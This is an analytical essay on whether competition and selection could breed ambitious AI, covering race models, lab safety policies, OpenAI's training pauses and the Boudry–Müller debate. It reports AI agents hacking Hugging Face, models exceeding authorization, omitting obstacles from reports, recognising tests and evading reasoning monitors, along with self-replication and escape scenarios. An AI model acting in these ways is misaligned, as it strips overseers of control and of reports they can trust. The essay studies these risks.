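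If both teams are careful, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.71. If one team becomes hasty, it wins two thirds of the time, but its expected value falls to 0.80 × 2/3 + 0.95 × 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.69, so it does better to stay careful.

| Teams | Score if all are careful | Score of one team that turns hasty | Score if all are hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
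| 2 | 0.713 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.638 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.480 |

With three or more teams, a team gains slightly by rushing, although every team ends up worse off if they all rush. Rushing raises a team's chance of winning by a third when there are two teams, from 50% to 67%, and by two thirds when there are five, from 20% to 33%. With five teams, the winner's AI becomes no more dangerous than before.

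Even with two teams, each will stay careful only while it trusts the other to. If one is hasty, the other can expect a payoff of 0.58 by staying careful and 0.60 by being hasty too. Reducing enmity would help more than reducing the number of teams. If each team valued a rival's safe success at 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would do better to stay careful as long as its rivals did, however many there were.

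The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. One likely reason is that if a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much caution it would have to sacrifice to catch up.

Real companies release models every few months, so each can respond to what the others did last time. This makes cooperation more likely than in a single decisive race.

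### Institutions that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that competition could also reduce people's power without a race to a decisive AI. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These people can strike, leave or withhold their money, so institutions have to take some notice of them. An institution that replaces them with AI may become faster and cheaper to run, and it no longer has to give way to them. If such institutions outcompete the rest, people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, possibly for good, without anyone seizing power.

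In this argument, the trait that spreads is institutions' independence from people, and no AI system has to be ambitious for that to happen. In the first stage of the two-stage version of Hendrycks's case, firms hand decisions to agents simply because agents are cheaper, and this argument explains that stage in more detail.

Anthropic gives some idea of how few people a large company may need. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and $35 billion in revenue over the previous 12 months, or $6.6 million per employee. That figure is high partly because sales grew faster than the company could hire. Anthropic also depends on chipmakers and cloud companies that employ far more people.

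*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That's a large assumption, because people who are losing jobs or influence can vote for restrictions long before they lose all their power. Kulveit and colleagues do think people can still prevent the outcome, but only with substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

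### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the slightly softer original wording, that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

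Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

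An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
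| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case that matters most for the selection argument, a close race against a careless or secretive rival. In that case, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. The policy resembles the behavior of a team in the two-team game, which stays careful as long as the other team does.

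The second commitment also becomes harder to trigger as the number of rivals grows, because it depends on evidence about all of them. If each rival had an independent 80% chance of convincing Anthropic that it was careful, the condition would be met 80% of the time with one rival and 41% of the time with four.

In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

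Competition was part of Anthropic's reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had done less than the company hoped. One company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. A report from the research institute RAND describes the highest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company without rivals would have faced the same obstacles, but it could have waited until it overcame them.

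Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it, had not yet arisen. The revision is therefore a case of a surviving company changing its own routine, which falls under transmission in the Price equation, and not of a careful company losing to a careless one. Competition can weaken safety measures before any company has lost a customer over them, so Hendrycks's premise is more plausible than a count of winners and losers would suggest.

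Careful routines can also spread between companies. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. The policy also led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It's less clear how much its rivals changed their conduct. A company can adopt a similar policy without showing the restraint it describes, and a law that requires a company to publish a framework can leave much of the content to the company.

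Escape clauses can spread in the same way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders regard the revision as a broken commitment, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the July version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) still contains the appendix on competitors.

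### Two pauses and a shelved model

Semafor reported that around the time of Anthropic's revision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Within six months, OpenAI had slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path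 to Astra*.

OpenAI did pause some training, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company continued smaller-scale training and its work on customer products. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a total.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for that work. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing. The saving would be a smaller share of the company's total costs, because it applies only to the monitored work, but it would recur each time.

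The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access.

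OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

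This decision is stronger evidence for human control than the withdrawal of GPT-4o's flattering update, because OpenAI acted before the public had used the model. It also concerned a trait close to ambition, since a model that goes beyond its authorization takes more access than it was given, although it may do so only to finish its task. OpenAI noticed the tendency and refused to spread it, which is how Boudry and Friederich expect artificial selection to work.

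On 17 November, OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, which reports the model's safety tests, says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz quotes some exceptions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, though poor reporting was one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI corrected the faults of GPT-6.1.

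Each time OpenAI paused, it had a visible problem. Its agents had entered other people's systems, and a model that ignores the limits of its authorization would annoy paying customers. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that outsiders couldn't see and customers didn't mind.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the only part of this the company will do alone is let outside evaluators work inside it, and it wants the rest to apply across the industry. Its revised policy makes caution conditional in the same way. This approach could work if all the leading developers agreed and could check on each other, but it commits Anthropic to little in the meantime.

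### Whether restraint cost market share

In October, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints, in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). Companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a measurement of how much safety measures have slowed Anthropic's progress.

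Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on how the US Defense Department could use its models, and the department barred it as a supplier. Anthropic's sales still reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The refusal evidently didn't stop the company from growing very fast, though it might have grown faster had it agreed.

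Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 145% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to competition over quality. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions possible seasonal effects and concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model. None of this suggests that customers left because Anthropic was too cautious, although safety work could have contributed to the slowdown by delaying better models.

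OpenAI did relatively well in the same quarter, even though it paused training in August and September. This is only weak evidence that pausing does no commercial harm, because a pause affects the models a company can sell months later. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra offers slightly better evidence. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If this is accurate, shelving the previous version did not leave OpenAI far behind.

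A longer delay could be much more expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new flagship model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, delaying it by two months would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

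Open models also limit how long a company can pause. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months. OpenAI's pauses of 14 and 11 days add up to about a fifth of that gap. A company could probably take such pauses now and then without losing its lead over open models, but if it stopped for four months while others continued, its customers might switch to a free model as good as its own.

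Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate of sales in the first half of 2026. It must pay this even if it slows down. The more a company has promised to pay, the harder it is to leave a finished model unsold. Companies choose to make these commitments, so competition over computing power can weaken their caution well before they make any decision about a particular model.

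There are too few leading companies, with too many other differences between them, to calculate a reliable covariance between caution and growth. The cases suggest that short delays do a company little competitive harm, but they don't show what happens when a careful company falls months behind.

### Whether audits and liability can make caution pay

In the worked example with five teams, a penalty of 0.02 points for every hasty team would make caution each team's best choice, whatever the others did. That is about 3.5% of the points a team could expect if all were careful. If inspectors caught only one hasty team in five, the penalty would have to be five times as large.

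Audits can raise the chance of catching a careless company. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in a 2026 pilot review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. If auditors can't check the repairs, their audits give rivals little reason to trust that a company has become safer.

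Anthropic's revised policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, independent experts must review a version with little or nothing redacted and publish their findings. A third party will also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and bad publicity seems to be the main penalty for a poor review.

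Such reviews could still help companies trust each other. Anthropic's second commitment takes effect only if there is strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and outside auditors could supply that evidence. A company can prove that its safeguards work without revealing how far ahead it is, which is the knowledge that does damage in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Liability would penalise companies directly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic expects it may be sued over harm its models cause and doubts whether it can insure itself adequately. The threat of a lawsuit could be enough to deter companies from risking moderate harms. If rushing a release earns $1.1 billion but adds a one-in-five chance of paying $10 billion in damages, the expected cost is $2 billion and a sensible company will wait.

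Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose rushing adds a one-in-2,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, far more than the company gains by rushing. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so rushing still pays. Courts would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which lowers the expected loss further. A regulator that punishes missing safeguards before anything goes wrong, as aviation and nuclear regulators can, doesn't face this limit.

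### From ambitious companies to ambitious AI systems

AI companies' efforts to grow very large don't make their models ambitious. A company could dominate the market with a model that never takes a password it doesn't need, while a small, unambitious company could carelessly release a model that takes passwords it doesn't need.

An ambitious company could nevertheless produce ambitious systems without meaning to. Customers pay for agents that finish long tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company trains its agents on such tasks and rewards them only for finishing. An agent that lacks a permission can stop and ask, or exploit a weakness to get around the restriction. Getting around it leads to more finished tasks, so training reinforces the habit, which may carry over to tasks where the extra access is useless. OpenAI says it is training its models to exploit such weaknesses less, but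 it has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That is too many for an isolated accident, but it doesn't establish how often agents overstep or whether they do so for any purpose beyond the task.

Competition can also make tests less effective at catching this habit. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate models would overstep in real use, and that 15 of those 20 also overstep in tests. Rejecting those 15 reduces the share of overstepping models from 20% to 6% (5 of 85). If models recognise tests more often and only 5 of the 20 overstep in them, rejecting those 5 leaves a share of 16% (15 of 95). A company that releases a model as soon as it passes, without improving the tests, will increasingly select models that behave well only when they recognise a test. This is a practical concern because there are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests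 more often than its predecessor.

AI models can pass on their habits most directly when they are used to build other models. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving themselves. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released with a "High" capability for self-improvement. An older model that writes the training tasks, grades the answers and edits the code for the next one has many more ways to pass on its habits than the models in the subliminal learning experiments, which did so through number sequences. Even habits that are visible in the material can be passed on if people no longer read it. CBS News reports that Anthropic warns of flaws that could replicate in future models and be hard to detect or remedy.

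Anthropic's policy also covers the possibility that a model would do this on purpose. It describes AI systems inside AI companies that could manipulate the training and deployment of their successors, and the evidence developers use to judge safety. A model that regularly did so would be ambitious in the full sense, because it would be gaining influence over its own lineage. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. That might be the only way to check so much material, but a searching model from the same lineage may have inherited the behavior it is supposed to find.

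## Dogs, aircraft and reactors: can designers control what is selected?

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on the similarity between an AI company choosing which model to release and a dog breeder choosing which puppies to breed from. Natural selection made wolves good at killing, but breeders turned their descendants into spaniels, so the result depends heavily on who selects and what they want. If people can keep choosing AI systems this way, fierce competition between systems need not produce ambitious ones.

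### More and less Darwinian processes

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) grades populations from paradigmatic cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Slime moulds are marginal because they have no clear divide between generations, and empires are marginal because they grow without having offspring. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, a population is closer to the paradigmatic end if copying is accurate but imperfect, some parts specialise in reproduction (as eggs and sperm do), small changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends on the individual's own features rather than on luck. Spore.fun's agents fell well short on the last criterion, since hype seems to have affected their success more than anything in their design.

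Boudry and Friederich care most about another dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can direct it by designing promising variants and by choosing which ones to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because even random variation produces different results when the chooser has a purpose. They borrow this dimension from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who applied it to culture. People once copied most of their customs without much thought, but they increasingly codify and redesign laws, languages and the like.

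The scale is a good guide to how much selection can build. An eye evolves through a long series of small improvements, and a process near the marginal end of the scale would probably never produce one. But selection may not have to build ambition from nothing. Language models learn from text written by and about people, many of them ambitious, so training could supply the tendency and selection would only have to spread it, which is far easier. In the example of agents A, B and C, the average rose without any new variant appearing.

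### Control of reproduction

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test because most of them choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems count as domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself that then competed.

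Domestication in this sense doesn't make a system safe. An army could have complete control over the reproduction of its AI weapons and use that control to select for efficient killing, and some dog breeds are dangerous even to their owners.

An AI system becomes feral when people lose control over its reproduction, not just over its actions. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that the boundary between domesticated and feral collapsed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In that incident, OpenAI lost control over what the agents did. It would also have lost control over their reproduction if the agents had gone on making copies that it couldn't stop.

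Boudry and Friederich rely on this test when they charge that Hendrycks proves selection only in Lewontin's minimal sense but draws conclusions that need blind selection. An instinct to stay alive and gather resources helps almost any wild animal leave more offspring, whereas a kennel dog that bites its owner may leave none. Hendrycks sets this difference aside in an appendix on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it greatly affects which traits one should expect. Darwin made a similar point when he wrote that people select for their own good and nature for the good of the creature itself.

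They also argue that selection would still not be blind if AI systems directed their own evolution, because a very capable system would plan its successors. This is much less reassuring than the argument about dogs. Breeders made dogs gentle because gentleness suited the breeders. If AI systems do the choosing, the outcome depends on what suits those systems, and foresight could make them better at spreading a trait people don't want.

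### Dogs and foxes

The best-known experiment on how quickly breeding can change behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started to breed silver foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Staff tested the young foxes by offering them food and trying to touch them, then bred from about 20% of the females and no more than 5% of the males. The tamest class of foxes whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. This class made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after about 40 years.

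If tameness is roughly normally distributed, parents chosen this strictly are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than their generation. Trut estimated that about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people was genetic, so each generation should have been about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the last (0.35 × 1.7). In the hypothetical calculation about GPT-4o, releasing the best-liked of eight candidates raised sycophancy by 0.43 standard deviations. A developer that selected against sycophancy as strictly as Belyaev's team selected for tameness could more than reverse that increase.

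The institute also used the method to breed a line of unusually aggressive foxes, as breeders of fighting dogs had done before.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and colleagues dispute part of the story. They trace the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century, so the experiment did not start with wild animals. They also doubt that selecting for tameness alone gave the foxes spotted coats and floppy ears, because some of these traits were already present on the farms. They do not deny that selection made the foxes tamer, and the comparison with AI depends only on that.

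A bigger problem for the comparison is that Belyaev's institute had state funding and could breed for tameness above everything else. A commercial fur farmer who did that would have fallen behind farmers who bred for better pelts, and AI companies face the same kind of competition.

### People who choose under pressure

Hendrycks accepts that people build and choose AI systems, but argues that competition limits their choices. A manager might prefer an agent that asks before it uses a password, but buy one that doesn't because competitors' agents finish the same work sooner. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one trustworthy lab discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another, and AI systems turn out as the lab intends. He considers this story highly improbable. He evidently thinks AI systems can be bred to suit their developers'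 wishes, but that developers with rivals will not be free to do so.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that when people select AI systems to hold users' attention, the harm comes from human motives such as profit, not from blind evolution, just as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. That is correct, but many smokers buy cigarettes while wishing they could stop, so a product can spread through purchases that its buyers regret.

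Breeders can produce aggressive animals without meaning to. Hens that share a cage may peck and injure each other, and a hen that bullies the others can be the best layer. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers may therefore be selecting for bullying. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole family groups by their output. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9%, and each hen laid 237 eggs a year instead of 91.

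AI agents could create the same problem for their owners. Suppose ten agents share a firm's computing budget and each normally finishes 10 tasks a day. One starts to reserve more computing than it needs. It then finishes 13 tasks, while the other nine finish 9 each, so the total falls from 100 to 94. A manager who ranks the agents individually will keep that agent and copy its settings. The manager controls reproduction completely and rewards only good work, yet still selects for taking more than the task needs. Boudry and Friederich are therefore wrong if they mean that ambition can spread only under blind selection. But the owner can correct the mistake, as Muir did, by measuring what the whole group produces.

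### What made flying and nuclear power safer

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to show that competition need not weaken safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard for passengers. Passengers want to travel safely, so airlines publicise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Engineers also learned more about the physics, and governments imposed rules. Neglecting safety can be very expensive for an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

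Competition has also made aircraft less safe. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and added software that could push the plane's nose down but left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, in the United States for 20 months. The grounding applied to every copy of the aircraft at once. In the earlier calculation about law-breaking agents, the law-abiding type won because of a penalty of this kind.

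Nuclear power is weaker evidence about competition. It has become one of the safest sources of energy for the amount it produces, even counting accidents and waste. Boudry and Friederich recall predictions that rival suppliers would instead erode safety by rushing to build cheap reactors. However, households can't choose their electricity by reactor design, and many of the companies that ran reactors had local monopolies or belonged to the state. Regulation and public fear probably did more for safety than customers did. Liability can't explain much of it in the United States, where the law has since 1957 capped what the industry must pay for an accident. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think safety rules became so strict that they held the industry back. If so, a regulator can overcome commercial pressure, though possibly with serious drawbacks.

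Safety has been profitable in aviation because crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and the customers are on board. These conditions are missing when an AI agent takes too much access. The agent's owner may never look at the logs and may profit from the extra access, while the harm falls on someone else. Better audits and liability rules could change that, but buyers of AI agents have less reason than air passengers to demand safety for themselves.

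### The breadth of AI and its hidden workings

AI also has a much wider range of uses than a reactor. Nuclear engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and trace the consequences of each. Inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on a few steps, such as enriching uranium. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, it could concentrate political power in a few hands, or it could escape human control, and regulators may not foresee every danger.

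Boudry and Friederich grant that this makes AI harder to regulate, but add that it also means more tests by more people with more criteria, none of which would favour selfishness. But when breeders select for many traits at once, they make less progress on each. If a breeder keeps the best 5% of animals on one normally distributed trait, the parents are 2.06 standard deviations above average. If the breeder instead selects on the sum of *k* unrelated traits, weighted equally, the advantage on each trait is only 2.06/√*k*, or 0.65 with ten traits and 0.21 with a hundred. Developers can get round this because, unlike breeders, they can retrain a model to correct several faults without finding a candidate that happens to be good at everything.

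Developers also understand AI systems much less well than engineers understand aircraft. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders changed animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the selection was never blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

People can select on behaviour without understanding its causes, but only if the behaviour they see is typical. Testing a potato for poison doesn't change how poisonous it is, whereas an AI agent may behave differently when someone is testing it.

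### Digital organisms that played dead

Boudry and Friederich consider the argument from deception circular because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria shows that selection can produce something very like deception in programs that have no aims. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

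Ofria worked with tiny programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and could copy faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to study mutations without the programs evolving to copy faster, so his system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

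Ofria had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. Some mutants responded to these inputs by not copying at all, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. When he made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, programs evolved that performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had about an even chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage's copying speed in the main environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

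None of these programs knew about the test or wanted to survive. A mutant that happened to stop copying on the test inputs left more descendants than one that didn't. Concealment therefore doesn't require a selfish agent to begin with, so Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity fails against this version of the argument.

Their other reply, that deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers reacting, is stronger. Ofria's programs reproduced rapidly with nobody watching each step, while AI companies release a few models a year and study each at length. Ofria also regained control once he stopped relying on a separate test and looked at what the programs did in normal conditions. The equivalent for AI would be monitoring agents during real work and comparing each version's access and spending with earlier versions'.

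### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, takes up the same dispute. Their "breeder" scenarios correspond to Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and their "ecosystem" scenarios to blind selection. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Their evidence includes Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how Tierra's programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, followed by hosts that resisted them and then programs that exploited the parasites.

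Boudry accepts Tierra as an example of blind selection but disputes how close current AI research is to it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the better versions reproduce. The April paper describes it as one of the techniques that are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry argues that this is still breeding, because the machine's designers chose the programming tests that determine which agents reproduce.

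Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Animal and plant breeders have mostly chosen traits that don't affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. Developers, however, select AI systems for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other species. Each round of selection could therefore make the next harder to control.

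Boudry replies that developers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades. These programs now play far better than any human and are as easy to control as ever. He is right that skill doesn't bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, so being able to control it reveals little about whether developers can control agents that write code and spend money. The claim about control also concerns ability rather than desire. A more capable model may be better at avoiding detection, so ambition would be penalised less often if it arose for some other reason. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. That fits the warning, though it is only one comparison.

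The next objection is that nobody is in overall charge of selection. When developers publish a model's weights, many users and companies can change it and select the versions they like, and some will select for offensive abilities or for evading filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He thinks breeders' different tastes make it less likely that all lineages will end up with the same trait.

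Having a variety of selectors protects against ambition only if few of them reward it. Dogs vary enormously in size and shape because breeders disagreed about those traits, but almost all breeds tolerate people because nearly every breeder wanted that. Similarly, if most customers reward agents that finish long tasks without stopping to ask permission, a habit of taking broad access could spread through many lineages of agents at once.

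### The July letter and the replies

Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, dated 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a thousand, 1,000 independent tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, and a popular agent might perform that many tasks in a few minutes.

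Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that all breeders worked this way until recently. The comparison understates the difference in scale, because a breeder who overlooks a rare fault has one dangerous dog, while a company that overlooks one in a model may put it into millions of conversations.

The paper also argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them replicate and so make an ecosystem possible. Boudry answers that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone. False eyes on a moth's wings help its lineage survive by fooling predators, whereas a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives people. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training methods, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

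This doesn't fit well with Boudry's earlier essay, which argued that deception harms a model's fitness because developers retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If developers penalise the deception they find, a model that deceives them successfully has an advantage. OpenAI also chooses between whole candidate models before releasing one, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. Deception does affect whether a model spreads, though the link may be weak.

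Boudry offers a better argument when he cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who observes that models have scored higher on alignment tests over time and that competition has encouraged companies to develop better alignment tools. Companies have a commercial reason to improve obedience, since customers want agents that do as they are told. But test scores are imperfect evidence of obedience if newer models are also better at recognising tests.

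The two sides disagree most about how near the danger is. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that self-improving systems were still running in closed test environments. By July, Müller and colleagues were writing that AI systems had already replicated without explicit prompting, and that others had copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They add that this did not happen through evolution. Palisade's tests on deliberately vulnerable computers showed that some models have the skills to copy themselves, but to evolve, a lineage must also sustain itself and pass on useful differences, which no agent has yet done for long without help.

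The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But he allows an exception when the possible harm is catastrophic, and both sides support the measure that matters most here, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

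### Whether imperfect control is worse than it looks

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry agrees that trying to eradicate feral AI would breed hardier strains.

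Smallpox shows that control can succeed without being perfect. Vaccinators never reached everyone, but they reached enough people to keep the average case from causing more than one other. Suppose each copy of a feral agent would produce five more if nobody interfered. If defenders destroy 90% of the new copies, each copy leaves half a successor on average, so the population halves every generation. A thousand copies would fall to about one after ten generations.

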